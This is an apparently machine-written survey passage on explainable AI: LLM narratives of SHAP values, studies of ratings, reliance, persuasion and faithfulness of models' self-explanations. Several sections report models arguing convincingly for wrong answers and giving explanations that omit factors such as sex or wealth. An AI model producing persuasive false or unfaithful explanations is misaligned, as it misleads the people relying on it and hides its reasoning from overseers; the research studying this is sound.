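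### Preferences between stories and charts

The pilot study in *LLMs for XAI* had 20 participants rate six narratives and six bar charts based on the same SHAP values. Twelve preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the charts and the rest had no preference. The researchers had chosen the narratives that scored best in their earlier comparison of prompts, so the pilot shows how people react to good examples.

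| Average agreement that the explanation … (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Narrative | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| makes the algorithm's workings understandable | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| is of use | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| shows when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| is easy to follow | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| gives enough detail | 4.17 | 2.99 |

The prompts contained three features with their values, averages and SHAP values, but nothing about how often the predictor was right. The narratives therefore had no real information about when to trust it, yet participants' trust ratings show that they felt the narratives helped with this. The narratives may also have seemed more detailed because GPT could add background that a chart lacks.

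Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *illuMinaTE*, tried to improve contextual fit by using theories of how people explain things. Their predictor uses five weeks of activity to estimate whether a student will pass an online course. A language model then selects reasons from an explainer's output according to one of several theories. Under the "abnormal conditions" theory, for example, it picks causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control. Under "relevance selection", it leaves out what the student already knows. Another prompt turns the selection into short feedback with advice on what to do next.

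The researchers asked 114 students to choose between explanations that they were told concerned their own performance in three courses. The students chose an iLLuMinaTE explanation 89.52% of the time, but each choice offered three of these and only one standard explanation, so random choice would have given 75%. The students still clearly preferred the iLLuMinaTE explanations, choosing each one, on average, almost three times as often as the standard one. The standard explanations also came with text and a graph, so the students were not simply choosing words over pictures.

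The ratings did not distinguish between the theories, even though the theories select different causes. A student whose main problem was outside their control might never be told about it under "abnormal conditions", yet might rate the feedback just as highly. A designer cannot tell from ratings alone which theory leaves out too much.

Swamy and colleagues also report that performance improved in a simulation by 13.5 to 20.7%, depending on the explainer. Participants chose an action, such as studying more regularly, and the researchers raised the matching features in recorded data and reran a predictor, so no student actually changed their behaviour or earned a better grade.

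The researchers had experts and GPT-4o judge accuracy instead of students. They broke the judgement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text relied solely on the explainer's results. Three experts agreed fairly well on these questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This kappa is not directly comparable with Feustel and colleagues' alpha, but the narrower questions probably improved agreement. Feustel and colleagues also suggest trying yes-or-no judgements.

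The checks also found a problem that the students' preferences could have hidden. With a basic prompt for contrastive explanations, which compare what happened with what might have happened, the model produced text based solely on the explainer in only 45 to 65% of cases. When the prompt had the model rephrase the question first, this rose to at least 98%. Fitting an explanation to the way people think can therefore lead the model to go beyond the explainer, though a better prompt largely fixed the problem here.

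### What readers are in a position to judge

Applicants are the best judges of whether a letter is readable and answers their question, and they know their own circumstances. Van den Bulck and colleagues found a false claim that an applicant had few job offers, which someone with several could spot. But the women who were wrongly told that their limited work experience had counted against them could not have detected that error from the text.

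Asking readers to rate faithfulness does not show them what drove the model's output. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports a study in which participants rated explanations of how language models write and summarise code. Their scores for faithfulness and usefulness did not differ significantly, which the paper interprets as evidence that people found faithful explanations useful. But the participants could not observe what had driven the model, so both scores may reflect the same general impression of the explanations.

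A language model can often predict readers' opinions. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), average human and language-model ratings of SHAP and counterfactual explanations had a correlation of 0.69 across 32 combinations of explanation and quality. This could make surveys cheaper, but it does not make opinions better evidence that an explanation is true. The language models' faithfulness scores were more closely related to an explanation's stability than to the results of a test that removes the supposedly most important features and measures how much the prediction changes.

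The case for taking readers' preferences seriously is still strong. People do not use explanations they cannot read, as Margaret's health app showed. Feustel and colleagues' lay raters gave the templates 2.49 out of 5 for usefulness. In the credit survey, two-thirds of respondents chose the wrong summary of the decision from a SHAP chart, even though the chart was completely faithful to SHAP. A fluent narrative with a small error in a minor feature might have left those respondents better informed.

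This argument works best when every candidate text has already passed a check against the SHAP table. The bank can then let applicants choose the version they find clearest without rewarding the false one about savings. If preference comes first, the bank has Herman's problem of selecting for whatever readers like to hear. Readers may also act on what they like. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people in which narratives made people follow an AI's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

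### Ratings when the researchers know the truth

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) argues that studies of narratives often lack convincing evidence that the narratives help people detect an AI's errors. Researchers have to control the quality of explanations themselves to find out whether it affects ratings.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared informative explanations with empty ones, which sounded explanatory but gave no new information. They divided 189 people into three equal groups and had them practise choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. After each attempt, one group received an informative explanation, another an empty one, and the third none. The informative explanations led to smaller errors on a later test than the empty ones, but people rated both as equally satisfying. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*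 (2025) found the same pattern in an experiment with chess puzzles.

People can also judge answers relatively well with explanations they rate poorly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and maths problems with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. People who saw the model's full reasoning correctly judged whether an answer was right 60.4% of the time, as often as any other group. Yet readers rated the reasoning and summaries of it least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

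In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations at four levels of accuracy. Their 200 participants saw line charts in which highlighting supposedly marked the region a simulated AI had used to classify each chart. The highlighting covered 100, 85, 70 or 55% of the true region, depending on the participant's group. After some practice, participants had to predict the AI's classifications, which they could get right half the time by guessing.

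| Correctness of the highlighting | Predictions correct | Said they understood how the AI worked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

At 70% correctness, participants did only about four points better than guessing, but two in five still said they understood the AI. With fully correct explanations, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict somewhat better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but this link mostly disappeared at lower levels of correctness. A bank that uses ratings to find bad explanations would therefore be relying on them where they are least informative. The study used highlighted charts, so a false sentence in a letter might have a different effect.

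Comparing texts side by side can make ratings more sensitive to errors. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), false explanations lowered trust when people ranked several responses. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of that study, people who saw responses in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. A loan applicant, who receives only one letter, also has nothing to compare it with. Even when people can compare answers, they do not always trust the better one more, as Łajewska and Balog found in *Trust Me on This* (2026) when they showed people pairs of answers from a system that draws on retrieved documents.

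People do better when they can see evidence for each claim. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses website visits. In their example, it reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchases. Hovering over the number shows that 67.3% of South African mobile users put something in their basket and 36% went on to the checkout. Readers can then see that 31.3% is the difference between the two, and that it is a percentage of all these mobile users, not just those who had filled a basket.

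Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, comparing these citations with program code and with no explanation. In the experiment where every claim was true, people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the other, the researchers planted errors, and people rated the false claims as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation. Because these results come from separate experiments with different tasks, they don't directly measure how well one group told true claims from false ones. But they do suggest that readers' ratings can reflect whether a claim is true when the evidence is in a form they can use.

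A loan letter could work the same way. If the applicant selected the phrase "lowered your risk slightly", the letter could show the savings account, its value and its effect of −0.03. If the letter wrongly said "raised", the applicant would see that word beside a minus sign, with a note explaining what the sign means. The letter would have no table row to show for the remark about having little to fall back on.

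## What readers do: experiments on understanding and decisions

Readers' ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how well they will use it. In most experiments on use, the reader plays a decision-maker, such as a loan officer, rather than an applicant. The reader sees the predictor's advice, with or without an explanation, and then decides.

### Measuring understanding and reliance

Researchers can test understanding by asking readers what the predictor will do. In *forward simulation*, the reader predicts its output for a new case. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader predicts how its output will change when the input changes. For example, an officer who has read the narrative about the 48-month loan might be asked whether a 24-month loan would bring the risk below 0.50. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same idea to language models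 that explain their own yes-or-no answers. A reader can pass these tests even when the predictor is bad, by correctly predicting its mistakes.

Decision accuracy measures whether the reader's own decisions are right. Suppose the predictor's advice is right in a share *q* of cases. The officer follows right advice at a rate *a* and rejects wrong advice, in favour of the correct decision, at a rate *r*. Then

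accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

If the advice is right 70% of the time, an officer with *a* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.40 gets 68% of decisions right. If an explanation makes the officer more trusting, so that *a* rises to 0.95 and *r* falls to 0.10, accuracy would rise slightly, to 69.5%, but the officer would accept 90% of the wrong advice instead of 60%. Researchers call following wrong advice *over-reliance*, and it can increase even when accuracy improves.

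An officer who agrees with the advice may also have reached the same view independently. Some researchers therefore collect a first decision before they show the advice, and then calculate two scores:

- **Useful switching:** among cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the reader switched.
- **Useful resistance:** among cases where the first decision was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the reader did not switch.

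### Loan decisions with a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used both scores to compare ways of presenting explanations. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a predictor's advice, which was wrong for three of the ten. They were split into five groups of 61 or 62. One group saw the advice without an explanation, and another could consult a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals. Two groups used a rule-based chatbot with buttons and menus to access the same methods. In one of these groups, the chatbot also steered people towards the features they had named as important. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which chose an explanation method and worded the answer.

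| Group | Correct decisions (%) | Agreed with right advice (%) | Rejected wrong advice (%) | Useful switching | Useful resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62 | 76 | 30 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 65 | 86 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Rule-based chatbot | 67 | 90 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Rule-based chatbot with steering | 64 | 85 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63 | 87 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

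The figures for right and wrong advice can be calculated from the published averages for accuracy and overall agreement, because everyone received seven right recommendations and three wrong ones.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and no group reached the 70% it would have scored by always copying the predictor. Every form of explanation made people less likely to stick to a correct first decision. With the GPT-4 chatbot, people rejected about 7% of the wrong advice and 13% of the right advice, so they were no better than chance at spotting the predictor's mistakes. The mistakes were hard to spot because the researchers had chosen two of the three from the predictor's high-confidence predictions.

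The experiment is weaker evidence against fluent wording than against explanations in general. Useful resistance was significantly lower with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard, but not significantly lower than with the rule-based chatbots, which are the closer comparison. People could also ask the GPT-4 chatbot anything, so wording was not the only difference. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group later, outside their preregistered plan. Each person's resistance score is based on at most three decisions.

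The researchers measured understanding by comparing the three features that people said had guided their own decisions with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's features matched the ranking least closely, although that group consulted SHAP more often than the groups with rule-based chatbots. But this measure counts disagreement as misunderstanding. An officer who knew exactly how the predictor weighed income but disagreed with it would score badly.

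According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant. The GPT-4 conversation group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the group without explanations.

People who found the explanations clearer were less likely to resist wrong advice (a correlation of −0.24) and were no more accurate. He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something. Some participants may also have treated the chatbot as a second adviser. They asked it questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?", and if GPT-4 agreed with the predictor, they got the same advice twice.

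In two experiments from 2026, explanations did not clearly help people reject wrong advice. Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations raised their reliance on wrong predictions by at least as much as their reliance on right ones, so average accuracy did not improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of decisions with appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow advice a little more in general, which helps as long as most of the advice is right.

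### Language models in the reader's place

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran five experiments on whether well-written narratives help people perform tasks. To keep the text quality high, they used the best methods from their group's earlier factorial study of household electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP values for 60 weekly forecasts into text.

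All 2,730 judgments came from the same two language models, and no people took part. The judges always saw the data and the forecast. In each comparison below, they also had the SHAP values both with and without the text:

| Judge's task | Correct without text (%) | Correct with text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guess how far off the forecast was, from four ranges | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| 2. The same, with a control text about a different week | 45.0 | 47.9 (right week), 45.8 (different week) |
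| 3. Say whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay similar if three inputs changed | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| 4. Guess the error after studying five solved examples, with or without texts | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| 5a. Recognise a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| 5b. Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0 | 15.0 |

None of the differences in the first four experiments was significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation does not make it useful.

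The first two experiments could hardly have shown a benefit, because SHAP values don't indicate how far off a forecast will be. In 29 of the 60 weeks, the error fell between 5 and 15%, so a judge that always picked this range would have scored 48.3%, more than any condition achieved. The results also varied between runs. Judges given the right text and apparently the same information scored 39.2% in the first experiment and 47.9% in the second, a larger difference than the text made within either experiment.

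The third experiment is the fairest test of understanding, because the judges had to say how the predictor would behave. They did 4.6 points better with the text. The uncertainty range includes both a substantial benefit and a small harm, so the result does not show that the text was useless.

The claim that texts inflate confidence also needs qualifying. In the first experiment, confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.33 with the basic data to 3.92 with everything, but adding the SHAP values and error statistics had already raised it to 3.81. In the second experiment, confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one about another week. A text about the wrong week should have made the judges less confident if they were reading closely. Their confidence rose slightly instead, though the rise narrowly missed significance.

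The fifth experiment has the most practical importance. The researchers corrupted the record of past consumption, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, then reran the predictor and SHAP. The narrators described the resulting SHAP values as if they made sense. When given these descriptions, the judges flagged only 15% of the corrupted forecasts, half as many as without them.

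With the text, the judges also raised fewer false alarms, calling 1.7% of normal forecasts unreliable instead of 5%. The share of corrupted forecasts they called unreliable fell too, from 30% to 15%. By this comparison, they could tell corrupted forecasts from normal ones about as well as before but had become more willing to accept any forecast, much like Marusich and colleagues' human participants.

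Greater acceptance is still dangerous if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a clerk enters the loan length as 480 months instead of 48. A faithful narrative would report that the loan's length raised the risk a great deal, and the letter would pass a check against the SHAP table despite the typing error. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text, so that smooth prose doesn't make them seem reasonable.

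The other results are limited because the judges were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can read a SHAP table, so a text that restates it adds little for them. Lay readers often struggle even with a SHAP chart, as the credit survey showed. Lukassen and colleagues expect people to do worse than the models because fluent writing may sway people more. That may be true of over-reliance, but a narrative could still teach people something the models could already read from the table. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests models as substitutes for human participants, had a similar problem. On one text-classification task, the models were so accurate without advice that advice could do little to improve their accuracy.

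### When conversation helped

Conversation clearly improved people's performance in two studies by another group. Participants had to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers, which were right on 84%, 72% and 57% of test images. They saw five images that all three had labelled identically, so only the explanations could help them choose. Each explanation was a picture marking the regions a classifier had relied on.

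Before building a chatbot to discuss explanations, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, had a human expert type the answers. The sixty participants believed they were talking to an AI system. After the conversations, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% for explanations from LIME and from 82% to 92% for Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map over the image. Everyone had a conversation and took the same test twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

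Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the expert with a language model and added a control group. Sixty people without a background in XAI either talked to LLaVA-1.5, talked to a version of it trained for the task, or reread the explanations for 15 minutes. Averaged over four explanation methods, their choices changed as follows:

| Group | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
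|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45 | 47 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46 | 54 |
| Trained version | 46 | 67 |

The control group rules out practice as the main cause. For SHAP, the score rose from 48% to 80% with the trained version, but only five people tried each combination of chatbot and explanation method.

The better chatbot also gave more accurate answers. To train it, the researchers had LLaVA-1.5 write conversations, used a second model to remove answers that looked false, and trained the chatbot on the rest. Three raters judged 80 to 87% of the trained version's sampled answers correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70 to 77% for the original. Its answers about the explanations on screen were also easier to understand. Accuracy and clarity improved together, as one would expect from a weak system with room to improve on both.

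These participants used the chatbot differently from He and colleagues' loan judges. They asked what the colours in a SHAP picture meant or how Grad-CAM made its heat map, and learned from the answers how to read the explanations. Nobody advised them on the choice, so they had no wrong advice to follow. The same was true in the studies of TalkToModel and SimXAI, in which people found facts about a predictor more easily through conversation.

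The researchers also deliberately chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more sensible explanations, to test whether people understood the explanations. Participants could therefore succeed by picking whichever explanation looked most reasonable, but this rule can fail outside the experiment. A bank that used it might reject a predictor that correctly learned the odd effect of savings and choose a worse one with more conventional reasons.

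### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A language model can also argue for something false. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three models to convince an audience that a wrong answer to a commonsense question was "definitely correct". People rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading GPT-4's explanation, and the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the explanations 4.85 for fluency and 4.68 for factual correctness.

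The rise was only about 0.1 for Claude and GPT-3.5. The models are hard to compare, because the ratings already differed by up to 0.78 points before anyone had read an explanation. The wrong answers were also plausible second-best options, so a reader who found one more convincing after reading a case for it was not being very gullible. For example, when the question was what the government sometimes has too much of, the model had to argue for "trouble".

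The models' methods of argument are more relevant to loan letters. GPT-4 Turbo classified 79% of GPT-4's explanations of commonsense answers as using selective evidence. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, over 90% of explanations reframed the question. Neither method requires a false statement. A letter that mentioned only the unfavourable features would be using selective evidence, even if every sentence matched the SHAP table.

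In a larger study, *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, generated an explanation supporting each one. About 65% of the time, people said their trust came mainly from the explanation. In those cases, they rated wrong answers at 4.53 out of 7 and right ones at 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers at 4.47 and right ones at 5.76.

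The near tie exaggerates the problem somewhat. People who knew an answer was wrong would usually have given their own knowledge as the reason, so the first comparison left them out. Across all answers, correct ones scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. The researchers also discarded the explanations that looked least trustworthy, and measured trust rather than decisions.

Wrong answers were most convincing when the explanation used a neutral tone and cited studies or statistics. Flattery and sympathy worked less well. The most persuasive explanations sounded like an expert's report, so a bank cannot count on a manipulative tone to make readers suspicious of false ones.

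*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) defines an explanation as misleading if it is both inaccurate and persuasive. The paper has no experiment of its own, but it distinguishes two kinds of inaccuracy. An explanation can contain a factual error, such as recommending *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* because it is "also in Paris". It can also give the wrong reason for the recommendation, such as the film's having a spy hero like James Bond. The film does have such a hero, but if the system only matched viewers with similar tastes, the hero played no part in the recommendation.

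A film fan can catch the mistake about Paris, but knowing films doesn't help anyone catch the one about the spy hero. Subject knowledge likewise doesn't help readers catch reasons added to a loan letter. Maes and colleagues recommend measuring both an explanation's accuracy and how much it changes people's choices, because neither measure alone shows whether it misleads.

### What the reader can check

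Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when the explanation is an argument they can check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a model that answered 60% of them correctly:

| Support | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Prediction with its probability | 47.0 |
| Prediction only | 48.5 |
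| Prediction with an expert's explanation | 55.5 |
| Prediction with a language model's explanation | 72.5 |

Only the readers of the language model's explanations beat the model itself. They agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. The formula for accuracy confirms the total:

0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%

These readers also gave their explanations the highest ratings for clarity and trust, so ratings and performance agreed, which is unusual. They still missed more than half of the model's mistakes.

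An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the passage and notice where the reasoning fails. A loan officer can't check a recommendation this way, because whether the applicant will repay depends on the future. A SHAP narrative explains what influenced the prediction but doesn't show that the prediction is right. The officer can confirm that the letter matches the SHAP table but can't tell from this whether the recommendation is one of the three in ten that are wrong.

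Fan and colleagues' results by subject partly fit this account. In mathematics and logic, where readers can follow the steps, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.95 against 4.98). In biology and health, they trusted wrong answers more (5.10 against 4.76). But wrong answers also got low trust scores in politics and history, perhaps because people already knew some of the facts. Trust also varied with difficulty. On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 and right ones 4.98, while on hard questions wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones.

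People seem to value evidence they can check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants overwhelmingly chose the underlying evidence as the most useful source of information, whether or not they also had an explanation. They also found explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or very confident.

Making an explanation faithful does not solve over-reliance, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction still gives the reader reasons to believe the prediction. The texts about corrupted electricity data followed the SHAP values and still made the judges more willing to accept bad forecasts. The dashboard tested by He and colleagues showed explanations without a language model to distort them, and people resisted wrong advice less than they did with no explanation.

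A loan officer can still check some of what a narrative mentions. If it lists no savings but the applicant has brought a savings statement, the officer has found an error in the data. Exact values make this kind of check easier than a vague reference to "your financial situation". None of these experiments tested such checks, because their participants knew nothing about the applicants beyond the predictor's data.

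### From one session to a working year

All of these experiments were short. Participants in the study by He and colleagues earned £4 plus 5 pence for each correct decision, and most had no background in machine learning. A loan officer, by contrast, uses the same predictor for months and answers to a manager for bad loans. Over that time, officers might learn to recognise the predictor's typical mistakes, but they might also stop reading the explanations.

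The AI in these studies was wrong unusually often, in 30% of the loan cases, 40% of the LSAT questions and 75% of Fan and colleagues' questions. If a bank's predictor makes fewer mistakes, loan officers get less practice at catching them and have less reason to look for them. The experiments could therefore underestimate over-reliance in daily work, although professional knowledge might reduce that over-reliance.

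Professionals have taken part in some studies, but often only to give their opinions. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations written for clinicians higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability, though higher acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right.

Average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over Fan and colleagues' 40 questions as the wrong answers accumulated. After a participant had "detected" ten wrong answers in a row, trust in the next answer was close to 2. However, the researchers counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so the long runs must come largely from people who gave low ratings to almost everything.

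People need feedback to learn how to judge a predictor. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants forecast demand for bicycles with help from either a chatbot or a panel of fixed questions, see how they and the model did, and then forecast new cases. A bank cannot give its officers feedback this quickly, because a loan may take years to default. It also never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even a long trial in a real bank could therefore count the bad loans that officers approved on wrong advice, but not the good applicants they turned away.

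## Is the explanation true of the model? Tests by changing the input

Claude Sonnet 4.6's letter to the German Credit applicant matched its SHAP table perfectly, but that does not show whether its advice to ask for a shorter loan was right. Changing the application and rerunning the predictor would test the advice more directly. Researchers use the same kind of test on language models that explain their own answers, where there is no SHAP table.

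### How a SHAP table can mislead

SHAP adds an applicant's features one at a time, so at each step it needs stand-in values for the features it has not yet added. The two common ways to choose these values can produce different tables when features are correlated.

Suppose a predictor uses only loan length. It gives a risk of 0.60 for 48-month loans and 0.20 for 12-month loans. Half the applicants want each length, and everyone who wants a long loan also wants a large one. The average predicted risk is 0.40, so for an applicant who wants a large 48-month loan, SHAP has to divide a difference of 0.20 among the features.

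One method takes the stand-in values from random applicants. Adding the loan amount then never changes the prediction, so length gets +0.20 and amount gets 0. The other method uses only values that occur together with the features already added. Every large loan is long, so if the amount is added first, the prediction rises to 0.60 and length adds nothing. If length is added first, it gets the whole 0.20. Averaging over both orders gives each feature +0.10.

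Both tables add up to 0.60. A narrative based on the second table could say that the large amount raised the risk and match the table perfectly, even though the predictor never uses the amount. The table does show how much knowing the amount helps someone guess the prediction. But an applicant would probably think the amount was a cause, ask for a smaller loan over the same 48 months, and get the same risk score.

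A weakness of the first method is that it runs the predictor on combinations nobody has requested, such as small 48-month loans. A more complicated predictor may respond oddly to these, which affects the SHAP values. Switching to another explainer doesn't solve this problem, since Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME ranked the same features quite differently.

### Many explanations for the same data

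Predictors that are equally accurate can also have different explanations. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

The formula fixes how much each feature really matters. Credit history, for instance, is spread evenly from 0 to 50, so it lies 12.5 from its average on average, and 2.5 × 12.5 = 31.25 points. Li then trained five accurate predictors and applied SHAP to each. Three of them are shown here:

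| Average effect on the score | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 25.4 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 22.6 |

All five predictors agreed on the top two features, but two of them reversed the order of delinquencies and utilisation. This modest disagreement does not show that SHAP was wrong, because the predictors differ and each table may describe its own predictor correctly. The disagreement matters more if a bank wants to say what makes people creditworthy in general.

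Li also proves that an explanation can look accurate and still fail when the mix of cases changes. Here the explanation is a simplified predictor whose overall error is within ε of the true model's. If its average error in some group of cases is at least δ higher than the true model's, and a share λ of the new cases is drawn specifically from that group, the gap in error on the new cases is at least λδ − ε. With δ = 0.20, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.25, the gap is at least 0.04.

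Li's remedy is to collect many explanations. In Li's system, RashomonLLM, one language-model agent is given examples with a fifth of the features hidden and writes rules for predicting the outcome. A second agent makes predictions from the rules, and a third revises the rules based on the errors. The system repeats this with differently worded prompts to produce, by default, 50 explanations. Language models then split the explanations into single claims, match those that mean the same thing, and keep each claim that appears in more than half of the explanations.

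The system therefore takes a majority vote instead of choosing the best explanation. If 30 of 50 explanations gave the loan's length as the reason and 20 gave its amount, the final text would mention only the length, and the reader wouldn't know that the explanations differed. All the explanations in a set also come from the same language model, so they may share the same errors.

Testing the rules against outcomes limits that risk. On data about customers leaving a bank, GPT-4o predicted 90.3% of cases correctly without an explanation and 92.1% with the full RashomonLLM system. With only the first, unrevised explanation, accuracy fell to 73.6%. However, Li defines a faithful explanation as one close to the true patterns in the data. RashomonLLM makes its own predictions, so its explanations would not show a refused applicant how the bank's existing predictor had reached its decision.

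### When a language model explains its own answer

A bank could also skip the predictor and have a language model decide on the loan and explain the decision. The text would probably read well and answer the applicant's question. Lukassen and colleagues' judges rated texts about equally whether or not the narrator had SHAP values, so readers may not notice that the explainer is missing. But there would be no table to check the text against, and the reasons may be plausible without being faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

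The model's behaviour can serve as evidence instead. Suppose a language model refuses the loan applicant, who is 58, in 80% of repeated runs. Researchers change one fact at a time, rerun the model, and count how often its explanations give that fact as a reason:

| Change | Refusals afterwards | Size of effect | Explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length from 48 to 24 months | 76% | 0.005 | 95% |
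| Savings account from none to some | 90% | 0.04 | 70% |
| Age from 58 to 35 | 40% | 0.38 | 0% |

The explanations nearly always cite the loan length, which hardly matters, and never mention age, which matters most.

The effect sizes follow the definition that Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use. If *p* is the probability of each answer before the change and *p*′ the probability afterwards, then

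effect = Σ *p*′ × ln(*p*′ / *p*)

For age, this is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38. Faithfulness is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often explanations cite them. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is −0.98.

This score doesn't measure the direction of an effect. Adding savings made refusals more common, so an explanation that said the lack of savings counted against the applicant would be false, but the score would record only that it cited savings. To catch this error, researchers have to compare the claimed direction with the change in refusals.

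A simpler test checks only whether explanations mention the facts that changed the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could pass this test by repeating its entire input. They inserted words into questions and checked whether Llama 2 70B's explanations mentioned the ones that changed its answer. The explanations left out such words 24% of the time on commonsense questions and 29% of the time on a task about pairs of sentences, so the commonsense explanations were more faithful by that measure. But the correlation between a word's effect and whether it was mentioned was only 0.08 for the commonsense questions, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. The commonsense explanations were wordy and repeated much of the question, including words that made no difference.

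Siegel and colleagues also count shifts in probability that leave the answer unchanged. A change that moves the probability of refusal from 1% to 49% matters more than one that moves it from 49% to 51%, although only the second flips the most likely answer.

### What the explanations left out

Matton and colleagues begin with two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills, but never sex.

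The main experiments used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the facts in each question and wrote versions with one fact removed or, for the bias questions, swapped between the two people. Each model answered every version 50 times. A single question contains few facts, so a statistical model pooled the results across questions.

| Faithfulness (90% interval) | Social bias | Medicine |
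|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. Individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, citing the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The question was then at least as ambiguous, so the references to wealth must have contributed to the refusals. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which does not appear in any of the explanations.

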